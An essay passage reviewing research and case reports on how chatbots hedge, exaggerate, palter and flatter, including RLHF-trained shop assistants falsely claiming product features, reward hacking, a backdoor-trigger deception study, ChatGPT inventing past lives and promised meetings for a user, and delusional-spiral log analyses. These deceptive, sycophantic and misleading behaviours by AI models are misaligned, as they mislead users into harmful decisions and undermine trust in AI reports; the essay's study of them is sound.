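None of these researchers gave people vague spiritual text from a current model and then measured what they came to believe or do. They could do this with methods they already use, by recruiting people who are weighing a real decision, such as whether to leave a job, and having each of them ask a chatbot about it. Half would receive the chatbot's reply to their own question, and half would unknowingly receive a reply it had written to someone else with a similar question. Everyone would then estimate how likely the chatbot was to write the same thing to another person, and say what they had learned about their own situation.

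If people given a reply written for a stranger were as sure it was about them as people given their own, the text would have given them a false belief. If they noticed the swap, vague replies would contain more information about the individual than they appear to.

To measure whether people act on the reply, researchers would need a third group whose chatbot said only that it could not tell from one question what they should do. People who ask about resigning are already more likely than others to resign, so only this comparison could show whether the vague reply changed anyone's decision. An ethics committee would probably require the researchers to explain the trick before anyone resigned, which would limit how far they could follow the consequences.

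## Measurements of how models hedge, exaggerate and fill space

If models sounded less sure when they were wrong, readers who can't check an answer would at least have a warning. Sadi and colleagues measured how often models give that warning unprompted. They asked five models 142 factual questions from standard tests of trivia, geography, clinical knowledge, law and common misconceptions. The models were Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

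The researchers asked each question both in full and without its key detail. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions, and they answered the rest. When they did answer, they were wrong on 39.1% of the full questions and 52.0% of the incomplete ones.

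### How little a missing hedge tells the reader

Of all the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge. Most of these were plain statements or contained a mild qualifier such as "generally" (73.2% of all wrong answers), and few used words such as "definitely" (2.1%). The share without a hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron.

The models did hedge more often when they were wrong, in 24.7% of wrong answers against 11.1% of right ones. A reader shown one wrong answer and one right answer, each picked at random, could use hedging to identify the wrong one about 57% of the time. In about 22% of such pairs, only the wrong answer has a hedge, so she would choose correctly. In about 8%, only the right answer has one, so she would choose incorrectly. In the remaining 70%, both answers have a hedge or neither does, and she would have to guess at random.

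Steyvers and colleagues used this success rate as their measure. Statisticians call it the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It ranges from 0 to 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Sadi and colleagues, who sorted the wording into three levels of certainty instead of two, got 0.56. A hedge is still worth noticing, because 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong. But 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong too, so the nurse should have taken little reassurance from the unhedged sentence about accreditation.

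Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or stated what the model had assumed. The nurse's question was similarly incomplete. Whether she should resign depends on her savings and on what the course would lead to, but the chatbot's reply included no questions about either.

These error rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. Fourteen questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw, and excluding those questions lowers the error rate on full questions to 34.1%. The researchers also relabeled 247 replies, mostly because their raters had counted requests for clarification as errors.

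In a smaller test in the same study, the models answered 50 harmless medical questions in 188 words on average when the user gave no identity, and in about 260 to 270 when the user claimed to be a patient, physician or researcher. Sadi and colleagues did not measure whether the extra words helped. Steyvers and colleagues had found that longer explanations make readers more confident in an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A nurse who mentions her job might therefore get a longer reply and trust it more, whether or not it is better.

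### Tests that pay for guessing

Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that language models answer even when they don't know because the usual tests reward it. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of that work, tried changing the scoring. They gave 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and told the models how much an error would cost. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and "I don't know" earns nothing, then an answer with probability p of being right is worth, on average,

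p − L(1 − p)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, the expected score from answering is above zero only when the probability of being right, p, is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). At a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure, and at 9 points, only if it is more than 90% sure.

The models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, which is worse than replying "I don't know" to every question. The instructions stated the penalty, so a lack of information about the scoring doesn't explain the guessing. The questions were obscure, though, so the result is little evidence of how often these models would be wrong on everyday ones.

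Kalai and colleagues also tested a partial fix. A model answered each question twice and gave an answer only if it judged the two answers consistent. Under ordinary scoring, this method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, because the model withheld some correct answers. Under scoring with stated penalties, the method raised every model's score. A developer who ranks models by accuracy alone would therefore reject a change that makes them more reliable. Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can always decline to answer.

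Their remedy targets errors that a grader can identify. The 2026 paper mentions replies with several vague claims as one thing that makes hallucination hard to define, and it avoids the difficulty by analysing errors in the abstract. A penalty would discourage the sentence about accreditation, but a grader with an answer key could not mark the threshold line wrong. Harsher penalties might even encourage such lines, since the lines themselves would not be penalised. To prevent this, graders would have to treat a reply that commits to nothing as a refusal to answer.

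### Automated raters that favour vague replies

Developers use reward models in place of human raters during training, and also use models as judges to compare finished systems. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models favor vague replies more than people do. For each question, they had GPT-4o rewrite a reply to exaggerate one feature, such as vagueness, jargon or length. They then had it rewrite the result without that feature, so that both versions were GPT-4o rewrites.

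One of their examples is a pair of answers to a question about the benefits of exercise. The specific version begins by saying that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague version says that it "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three commercial models acting as judges.

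The reward models' choices differed from people's on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness, and the models chose the vague version much more often. The commercial judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also tended to favour vague replies. They picked the more flattering reply about 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it roughly 50% of the time.

For these questions, people preferred specific answers, while the software that stands in for human judges favored vague ones. This complicates the idea that chatbots are vague because people like vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which is that vague statements are harder to prove wrong and so get fewer low marks in the training data. Their questions for testing vagueness were about computer science, where readers expect detail. People might judge differently when they ask whether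 to change their lives and a specific answer would be unwelcome.

The researchers also retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version was labelled as worse. The models' average disagreement with people across the five features studied fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

### The Bullshit Index

A rater's preferences show what training might encourage, but not whether a model departs from its own estimate of the truth. Liang and colleagues designed their Bullshit Index to measure that. For each statement they need the model's belief p, a probability between 0 and 1 that the statement is true, and its claim y, which is 1 if it tells the user the statement is true and 0 if it tells them it is false. The index is

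BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. A value near 0 means that the claims follow the beliefs closely, and a value near 1 means that they are almost unrelated.

A model might assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 to four statements. If it claims that the first two are true and the last two false, the correlation between its beliefs and its claims is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it claims that the first and third are true and the others false, the correlation falls to 0.14 and the index rises to 0.86. If it claims the opposite of everything it believes, it is a liar in Frankfurt's sense, and the correlation is −0.99 but the index is again 0.01. The index alone is therefore not a score for honesty, because the liar and the honest speaker differ only in the sign of the correlation.

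The index also rises when a model simply calls more statements true. If the same model calls the first three statements true and only the last false, its claims still follow the order of its beliefs, but the index is 0.35. A salesman who asserts anything he considers at least 20% likely has a low standard of evidence. That is a different fault from ignoring the evidence, but the index doesn't distinguish between them.

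### A shop assistant trained to please

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) reported that this kind of training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. Liang and colleagues cite that work as a demonstration of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. In their own experiment, they used a simulated shop to track how a model's claims departed from its beliefs.

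In each scenario, a customer wants a product with a certain feature and has three options, but can see only their prices. The assistant has a list of each product's features. For the cheapest product, the researchers listed the feature the customer wanted as present, listed it as absent, or left it out. They tested two small models, Llama-3-8b and Llama-2-7b, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. They used another model to record what the assistant claimed in its replies.

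| What the list said about the feature | Llama-3-8b claims it is present, before | Llama-3-8b, after | Llama-2-7b, before | Llama-2-7b, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

The bottom row is the most troubling because the assistant had the correct answer. Missing knowledge can explain some of the guesses in the middle row, but after training, Llama-3-8b also claimed a feature in about two-thirds of the cases where its own list ruled the feature out.

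Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still largely knew the facts but was no longer committed to reporting them. Its beliefs, measured with separate multiple-choice questions, had changed less than its claims. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, more than a quarter of its range. Some of that rise presumably reflects the model's greater readiness to say yes, since after training it claimed the feature in most cases, regardless of what was listed.

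The result seems to conflict with what Ouyang and colleagues found for InstructGPT, which made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks that required sticking to a source. The results probably differ because the raters had different information. A rater who has the source can mark down an invented detail, but the customer in the shop could see only the price. The nurse's position was more like the customer's, unless she opened the register. If this explanation is right, giving the raters the feature list should remove much of the effect.

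### Empty rhetoric did less harm than selective truth

Liang and colleagues also sorted misleading replies into four kinds. Empty rhetoric is flowery language that adds no substance. Weasel words are qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, such as "many experts say". Paltering uses true statements to mislead, and an unverified claim asserts something without evidence. An AI judge labelled the replies, and how far people agree with such labels is a separate question. After training, empty rhetoric in the shop increased by 39.8%, weasel words by 26.8%, paltering by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%.

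In one of the paper's examples of paltering, a customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Options A and C have one, but the list does not specify option B's filter. Before training, the assistant named A and C and said that C was the cheaper, at $302. After training, it recommended B as the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement", at $268, and praised it for being bagless, without mentioning that B's filter was unspecified. It also called B a popular choice among customers, which nothing in the list supported, so the example contains an unverified claim as well as paltering.

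The researchers scored how well each purchase served the customer, then fitted a regression to the scores to find out which kinds of misleading language did harm. Each coefficient estimates how much the score changes when a reply contains one of the four kinds and the other three stay the same. A negative coefficient means a worse purchase.

| Kind of language | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
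| Empty rhetoric | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Weasel words | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Paltering | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |

Empty rhetoric did not measurably worsen customers' decisions either before or after training, but the harm associated with paltering almost doubled. This is evidence against the view that fluent emptiness is the main danger, because the damage here came from replies that gave customers specific reasons to buy the wrong thing.

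Poor labelling alone is unlikely to explain the result. Labelling errors usually pull a coefficient towards zero, but paltering had a large coefficient even though the AI judge agreed with people about as often on paltering as on empty rhetoric. But the researchers did not assign kinds of language at random, so replies that contained paltering may have differed from the others in other ways that affected the purchase.

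Empty rhetoric also had little chance to do harm in the shop, because the customer arrived with a definite requirement, and "superior picture quality" doesn't show whether a television has the right screen. The nurse was still asking what should count as a reason to leave, so a phrase about thresholds could serve as the criterion she lacked. There is also no agreed score for how well a resignation turned out, so nobody could run the same regression on decisions like hers without first deciding what a good outcome was.

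### Beyond two small models in a shop

The comparison before and after RLHF used two models that were already old in 2025 and were trained to please customers in one narrow setting. Liang and colleagues also tested the trained Llama-3-8b on BullshitEval, their own collection of 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of assistant, including financial advisers and dating coaches. The effect carried over to these other subjects but was much weaker, with the four kinds of misleading language rising by only 7.9% to 9.9%.

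For larger commercial models, the researchers could vary only the instructions. Telling models to reason before they replied increased empty rhetoric and paltering, by 20.9% and 11.5% respectively in GPT-4o-mini. Most of the models, which date from around 2024, were not built for long reasoning, so this finding may not hold for current systems. Putting the assistant in a conflict of interest, where it served both the user and a company, increased all four kinds. This finding applies to a meditation school that runs its own chatbot.

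On BullshitEval, the index was 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, which would mean almost complete indifference to truth. These values deserve little weight. The researchers included only scenarios that told the model about a defect, so its beliefs about the defect may have varied too little for its claims to correlate strongly with them. The index values also do not match the correlations printed in the same table.

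The weasel-word category has a different problem. The judge's instructions list "some", "many", "might" and "could" among the signs, but Sadi and colleagues count "might" as a hedge, and readers need more hedges where a model is unsure. A chatbot that says "This course might be accredited" is being evasive if it has the answer and honest if it doesn't. Liang and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini used weasel words in 91% of its replies to one set of questions about conspiracy theories, but the words alone don't show how many of those replies were evasive.

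### Belief in an answer and willingness to defend it

The index depends on probabilities read from inside a model. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) instead asked Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash to report, after each answer, how likely it was to be true and, separately, how firmly they could defend it if challenged. The researchers call the second number commitment.

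Reported belief and commitment diverged when an answer was deceptive. On one set of ethical dilemmas, instructing Qwen to give a wrong answer lowered its reported belief by 0.813 on a scale from 0 to 1, while commitment fell less. Asking for a persuasive answer could raise commitment without raising belief as much. When people compared pairs of deceptive answers, they said they would rather follow the one with higher commitment 78% of the time. To report commitment, the model had to consider how coherent and persuasive its answer was, so this result partly shows that models can recognize persuasive writing.

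Low reported belief was a good sign of deception. It separated deceptive answers from others with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the researchers had asked for a falsehood, and up to 0.89 when the model deceived under pressure from the scenario without being asked to. It could fail for models trained to answer falsely whenever a hidden trigger appeared, because some of them reported high belief in their false answers.

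The study doesn't count ordinary mistakes as deception, and the nurse's accreditation may have been such a mistake. A model that filled in the detail as a plausible guess might report a moderate or high degree of belief in it.

### Spiritual language and generic self-description

When instances of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other, they drifted into spiritual language without being prompted to. Anthropic reported this in May 2025 in the model's system card, the document where it describes its tests of the model.

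Those conversations had no human reader, so they could not have misled anyone. They suggest that the style can appear without a question about meditation. A slight tendency may also grow as each reply becomes the prompt for the next. If one copy expresses gratitude, the most likely reply is even warmer, and neither copy has outside obligations that would lead it to change the subject. A human user normally would change the subject, though one who answers in the same spirit might not. This is only a possible explanation, and testing it would require conversations in which researchers varied how the second speaker replied.

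A model's remarks about itself can be general enough to fit many models. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether such remarks describe the particular model that makes them. Across nine sets of tests, they measured how often each model behaved in certain ways, such as giving up a correct answer when the user objected. They then asked the models to predict their own rates. The twelve entries came from six laboratories and included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

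When models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to objections 0% of the time on every subject. Showing models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but when the researchers asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. Larger models were better at predicting the behaviour of AI assistants, but no better at identifying what was specific to themselves.

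Each of these predictions was a definite rate that measurement could refute, but they were generic, like the sketch that Forer gave to all his students. They were also flattering, since models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for an AI agent in general.

So if the nurse had asked the chatbot whether it ever invents credentials, its answer would have been poor evidence of whether it does. Blandfort and Pawar predicted a model's behaviour much better, with a correlation of 0.53, by averaging the measured behaviour of other models instead of using the model's self-reports.

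## Logs, case reports and interviews from real use

A model's account of itself is poor evidence of how it behaves, so records of what it wrote to real people should be more useful. Micky Small, a screenwriter in her fifties in southern California, has such a record. Over about two months in 2025, ChatGPT told her unverifiable stories and then made promises that anyone could check.

### Two promised meetings

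*ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) recounts that Small had been using ChatGPT to outline scripts when it suddenly told her it had been with her "through lifetimes" as her scribe. She thought this was crazy. The chatbot went on to say that she was 42,000 years old and that in 1949 she had owned a feminist bookstore with a soulmate she had known in 87 earlier lives. It named itself Solara and said she was living in "spiral time", in which past, present and future happen at once. By then she was spending more than ten hours a day with it. She says she repeatedly asked whether any of this was real and that it never took back its claims.

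Some of these claims are specific but impossible to check. "Eighty-seven lives" is precise, but there is no record of past lives to compare it with. Exact figures might still make the story more convincing to a reader who associates them with knowledge.

The chatbot then told Small that her soulmate would meet her on 27 April, just before sunset, at a bench in a nature preserve near Santa Barbara. It described what the woman would wear. According to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, Small expected to meet a fellow writer named Aven. She visited the preserve beforehand and couldn't find the bench. The chatbot said it had got the location slightly wrong and moved the meeting to a city beach a mile up the road.

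On the evening itself, Small waited by the lifeguard stand until half an hour after sunset, and nobody came. When she asked what had happened, the chatbot dropped the Solara voice and apologized for leading her to believe that something would happen in real life. Soon afterwards it resumed the Solara voice and told her that her soulmate hadn't been ready and that she was exactly where she was supposed to be.

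After the excuses, the story was again impossible to disprove. An empty beach counts against "she will be there at sunset", but it is what one would expect if the soulmate wasn't ready. Small could have avoided this by asking in advance what it would mean if nobody came, although few people would think to ask that about a date they were looking forward to.

Small still believed the chatbot after nobody came to meet her at the beach. It then promised her a creative partner who would help her career, as well as a wife, and gave a new meeting time of 3:14 p.m. on 24 May at a Los Angeles bookstore. Again nobody came. This time Small confronted the chatbot, which replied that it had led her there twice and that it might be just "the voice that betrayed you". She stopped believing it and reread the transcripts to find out how it had happened.

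That confession is as unreliable as the promises were. It continues the drama in the same grand style, with the chatbot now playing a traitor, and doesn't explain why the text took this turn.

Small still uses chatbots after the two failed meetings and finds them helpful, but she forces them back into what she calls "assistant mode" when she feels drawn in. Bond also describes her as believing in past lives, an interest that long predates ChatGPT. That belief is consistent with her experience, because the failed meetings are strong evidence that the chatbot could not foresee her future but hardly any evidence about reincarnation.

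Her case suggests that vague and checkable text can be more persuasive together than alone. Talk of spiral time alone would not have sent her to a particular beach, and she probably would not have gone just because a stranger messaged her its name. The weeks of stories gave her a reason to trust the date. Small says the chatbot was reflecting what she wanted to hear and also expanding on it.

NPR saw transcripts of the promise and of the later confrontation. Small is emphatic that she never prompted the chatbot to role-play or asked about past lives. That may well be true, but she had been writing fiction with it, and a model that has been continuing screenplays could start writing one about the user without being asked. Only the full log, including whatever the system remembered from earlier chats, could show how the story began.

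### Logs from 19 users

Researchers have complete or partial logs from a small group of people. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 users who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some volunteered through a survey open from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe AI has harmed them. Where the researchers could identify the model, most chats were with GPT-4o, which Small also used.

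The researchers read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes, each describing something a message might do. Some codes apply to the chatbot, such as claiming to have feelings, and others to the user, such as expressing isolation. There were too many messages to code by hand, so a Gemini model read each one along with the three before it and scored how well it fitted each code from 0 to 10. The cutoff for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for the rest. People then checked a sample of 20 messages per code.

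| What the message does | Share of the chatbot's or user's messages, averaged across users | Matches in the sample that most human raters upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms the user or their ideas | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot brings in themes such as awakening or emergence | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
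| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The figure for sentience is fairly reliable, but the one for grand significance is not. If people upheld only 4 in 13 of the matches throughout the logs, the true share would be nearer 12%, though 13 messages are too few for a good estimate. The three human raters agreed well about sentience but had trouble agreeing about grand significance, and no message in the sample struck all three as a clear case of it. "I am conscious" is a fairly definite statement, but deciding whether a compliment has cosmic implications takes interpretation. Vague praise is therefore hard to count, even for researchers who have written down what they are looking for.

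In the logs, users came to these beliefs in several ways. One user asked for mind-blowing insights about reality and ended up developing a "Stillness Wave Theory" with the chatbot. Another challenged the chatbot's claims about AI sentience with evidence from articles and acquaintances, which the chatbot dismissed. A third, whose case resembles the nurse's, first asked for career advice, then moved on to spiritual life and romance, and eventually planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing.

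Six of the 19 logs contained rituals, many of them meant to preserve a particular persona. One user asked for a message that would keep the chatbot's personality alive despite its safeguards. The chatbot wrote one describing her as "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed", and the user pasted it into new conversations. The chatbot then wrote that the message had caused "emergent behavior". A simpler explanation is that a model given a description of a holy and untamed character will write as one. The same text would probably produce a similar character in another user's chatbot, so a persona could spread between users even if nothing persisted after a chat ended.

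### What went with longer conversations

Moore and colleagues also studied conversation length. Half of the 4,761 conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. Claims of sentience and statements that gave the user grand significance were also associated with longer conversations.

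The analysis mostly shows that romantic messages are concentrated in long conversations. If two messages both come halfway through their conversations, the one followed by more messages is in the longer conversation. The analysis therefore doesn't establish that flirting and flattery keep people talking. Romance may prolong a chat, or people may reach romance only after talking for a long time, and the researchers acknowledge both possibilities.

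The order of messages within a chat is slightly more informative. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest itself, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

The sample cannot show how often any of this happens to chatbot users, because everyone in it had reported harm. The researchers also left out logs without signs of delusion, which is why delusions appear in all 19. The sample also cannot show that these messages caused the harm. GPT-4o may have told many users that their ideas were momentous, and most of them may have ignored it. To find out, researchers would need to apply the same codes to logs from equally heavy users who came to no harm. Moore and colleagues want companies to share borderline cases as well as confirmed ones, which would be a first step toward that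 comparison.

*DelusionEval* (2026) took 677 conversation histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals and measured how current chatbots responded to them. The chatbots still showed the behaviours found in the original spirals. This is a hard test because each history already contains a chatbot going along with the user, and a model that would never have started such a conversation might still continue one.

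### Whether the chatbot leads or follows

A user with delusions may draw a chatbot into them, rather than the reverse. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to separate the two directions of influence using logs from 19 people, gathered largely through the same support group. They labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message raises the odds of further ones, from the same speaker and from the other, by an amount that fades with each turn.

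The statistical model fitted the logs much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. A delusional message from the user had a far stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than the chatbot's had on the user, but that effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user took 0.8 of a turn to halve, so it was the larger of the two after about two turns. Both effects were small by then. The estimates imply that, at that point, a single chatbot message raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by only about a fifth.

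Effects like these can build up when delusional messages come in quick succession. The chatbot's own earlier delusional messages had the largest accumulated influence on it, roughly tripling, on average, the odds that its next message would be delusional. This fits the drift into spiritual language when two copies of a model talk to each other. It also suggests that starting a new conversation may help, if the system doesn't carry over memories of the old one.

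None of this proves that chatbots cause delusions. The method tests whether adding the chatbot's messages to the user's own earlier messages improves predictions of what the user writes next. A week without sleep could make a user's messages more and more delusional while the chatbot echoed them, and the method might count this echoing as influence. Mehta and colleagues say that the decisive experiment, which would vary how a chatbot treats people at risk, would be unethical.

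### What clinicians disagree about

News reports often call these cases "AI psychosis". Psychosis covers hallucinations and disorganized thought as well as delusions, but the published cases are mostly about delusions. Moore and colleagues therefore write "AI delusions", which names a symptom instead of a diagnosis. Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and his co-authors used the term "artificial intelligence-associated delusions", which leaves open what caused what, in the title of a March 2026 paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry*.

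The more important disagreement is about what causes the delusions. On one view, user and chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs, much as two people can in what psychiatrists call *folie à deux*. The user offers an idea, the chatbot validates it, and the user becomes more certain and returns with a more elaborate version. On the other view, the chatbot supplies the subject of a delusion that would have developed anyway. People with delusions have long drawn on the technology around them. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that a machine was influencing them, and radio and television later shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them.

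The largest collection of reports fits either view. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 reports from people who said chatbots had harmed them and 90 from their relatives, partners and friends. Clinically experienced raters found descriptions of delusions in 102 of the 185 reports, and 50 of those 102 indicated that the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Nearly a third of all the reports mentioned a relationship breaking down, about a sixth mentioned a lost job, and four described a death by suicide.

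A first episode in someone with no psychiatric history would be some evidence for the feedback view. The raters suspected a new illness in 44.9% of the reports, but the records of earlier illness are incomplete. Of the people who wrote about themselves, 54.7% mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 8.9% of the reports from relatives and others, whose form did not ask about one. Families may also not know about earlier episodes.

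Among the 102 reports with delusions, the most common theme was that the AI was conscious (47 reports). Religious themes appeared in 18, and mystical or "technospiritual" ones in 17. A single report could count under several themes, so at most about a third involved spiritual content of either kind, which is less than the press coverage might suggest.

The reports in the collection also came from the Human Line Project, whose chief executive is one of the authors, so they can't independently confirm the log study. People had chosen to report harm, and nobody verified their accounts. Morrin and colleagues therefore present their findings as an early signal and don't estimate how common the problem is.

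Vagueness also makes diagnosis harder. The standard psychiatric manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in the face of conflicting evidence. Small's belief in the meeting did change, though only after two failures. A clinician would struggle to test whether a patient's belief in "spiral time" is fixed, because it is hard to find evidence that conflicts with it. Many people also believe in past lives as part of their religion, which is not in itself considered a sign of illness. Clearer warning signs include losing sleep and no longer seeing friends.

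### An update that agreed too much

Those who favour the feedback view usually blame sycophancy, and OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 was an unusually clear example of it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

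OpenAI traced the change to how it had rewarded the model. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that it had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Each of these changes had looked beneficial by itself, according to a passage that Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes. Expert testers had raised doubts about the model's behaviour before the release.

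An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the model's sycophancy to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. That seems right, because people rate a reply when they read it, long before they learn what happens if they follow it. Someone told that her soulmate will be on the beach on Sunday might give the message a thumbs-up on Friday. If she comes back on Monday to mark it down, her first rating may already have influenced the model's training.

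The update alone cannot explain Small's case. Her chatbot was already telling her about past lives in early April. The update was in use on the evening she waited at the beach, but the bookstore meeting came almost four weeks after OpenAI began to withdraw it. Users went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, a model that drew criticism for sycophancy, including from OpenAI, until the company retired it in February 2026. Morrin and colleagues found that most of the harms in their reports began between April and September 2025. They mention the update as a possible factor, along with ChatGPT's new ability to remember earlier chats and its growing number of users.

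### How agreement can escalate a belief

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. In the model, a sycophantic chatbot could still make her dangerously confident in something false. Stopping the chatbot from stating falsehoods or warning the user that it might be sycophantic did not remove the effect.

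A simpler example than theirs, with invented numbers, shows how true statements can do this. Suppose a user gives a 10% chance to the idea that she has discovered a new law of physics. If she has, two-thirds of the relevant facts favour her idea, and if she hasn't, only one-third do. An impartial chatbot would report facts at random, so each favourable fact should double her odds. A sycophantic chatbot also reports only true facts, but it always picks favourable ones. If she takes it to be impartial, then after five favourable facts her odds have doubled five times, and her probability should be

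(0.1 × 2⁵) ÷ (0.1 × 2⁵ + 0.9) ≈ 78%

She reasoned correctly from what she believed about the chatbot, but she wrongly assumed that the facts it gave her were a fair sample. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with any of the five statements. Liang and colleagues would call the chatbot's selection of them paltering.

Now suppose someone has warned her, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that the chatbot only reports good news. Five favourable facts in a row then count for less, because a chatbot like that would also supply them. Her probability should rise to about 19%. If she had put that chance at 50%, it should rise to only about 11%. In this example, the warning removes most but not all of the effect, and it removes more if she takes it more seriously.

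In this example, the warned user is protected because she can recognize a one-sided run of facts, which is harder to do with text like Solara's. A reader can ask whether five facts about her theory were selected fairly, but nobody knows what an unbiased sample of statements about spiral time would look like. The models also describe how an ideal reasoner would respond, so they show that a user can spiral without being foolish or ill, but they cannot show how many real spirals started this way.

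### What OpenAI's 0.07% counts

OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* in October 2025, after updating its default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. The company estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of "mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania" (quoted in Raicu, *About chatbot psychosis*). ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

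The 560,000 figure counts people who show signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause, so it doesn't mean that ChatGPT made them psychotic. Any large population will include many people in a psychotic or manic episode in a given week. We can't tell whether 0.07% is higher or lower than expected without knowing what share of similar people would show such signs in their writing if they had never used a chatbot.

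Rare conditions are also hard to count automatically. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would by itself produce a rate of 0.05%, most of the total. OpenAI has said its numbers are rough. Missed cases are likely too, since the category is for emergencies and a user who is cheerfully choosing a dress to meet her soulmate from 87 former lives might not look like one.

### Gurus on demand

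Most people who ask chatbots about spiritual matters presumably never come near such a category. ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026), an Associated Press story from August, describes a family in Chennai, India, whose 27-year-old relative died in a car crash. A well-known guru told the grieving mother that this was the work of karma and that she should use it to connect with her inner nature. Her sister, Kripa Vaidyanathan, a yoga instructor, called this cruel and unhelpful. The family turned to ChatGPT, which was available at any time and which Vaidyanathan found easier because "ChatGPT is not judging you".

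In this case a human being made the hard-to-check spiritual statement, and it gave no comfort. Vaidyanathan valued the chatbot's patience and lack of blame, neither of which depends on its being right about karma. The family has since found a human guru they consider compassionate, though he has limited time. If a mourner takes a chatbot's words only as comfort, the view that spiritual text asserts nothing describes her use of it quite well.

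Some gurus now offer their own chatbots. The Indian teacher known as Sadhguru has an app that answers questions from a database of his teachings. Deepak Chopra, whose tweets Pennycook and colleagues had people rate for profundity, has a "Digital Deepak" that draws on decades of his talks and writings. Users can check such a chatbot's answers against what the teacher has said, which would show whether the answers are faithful to his teachings but not whether the teachings are true.

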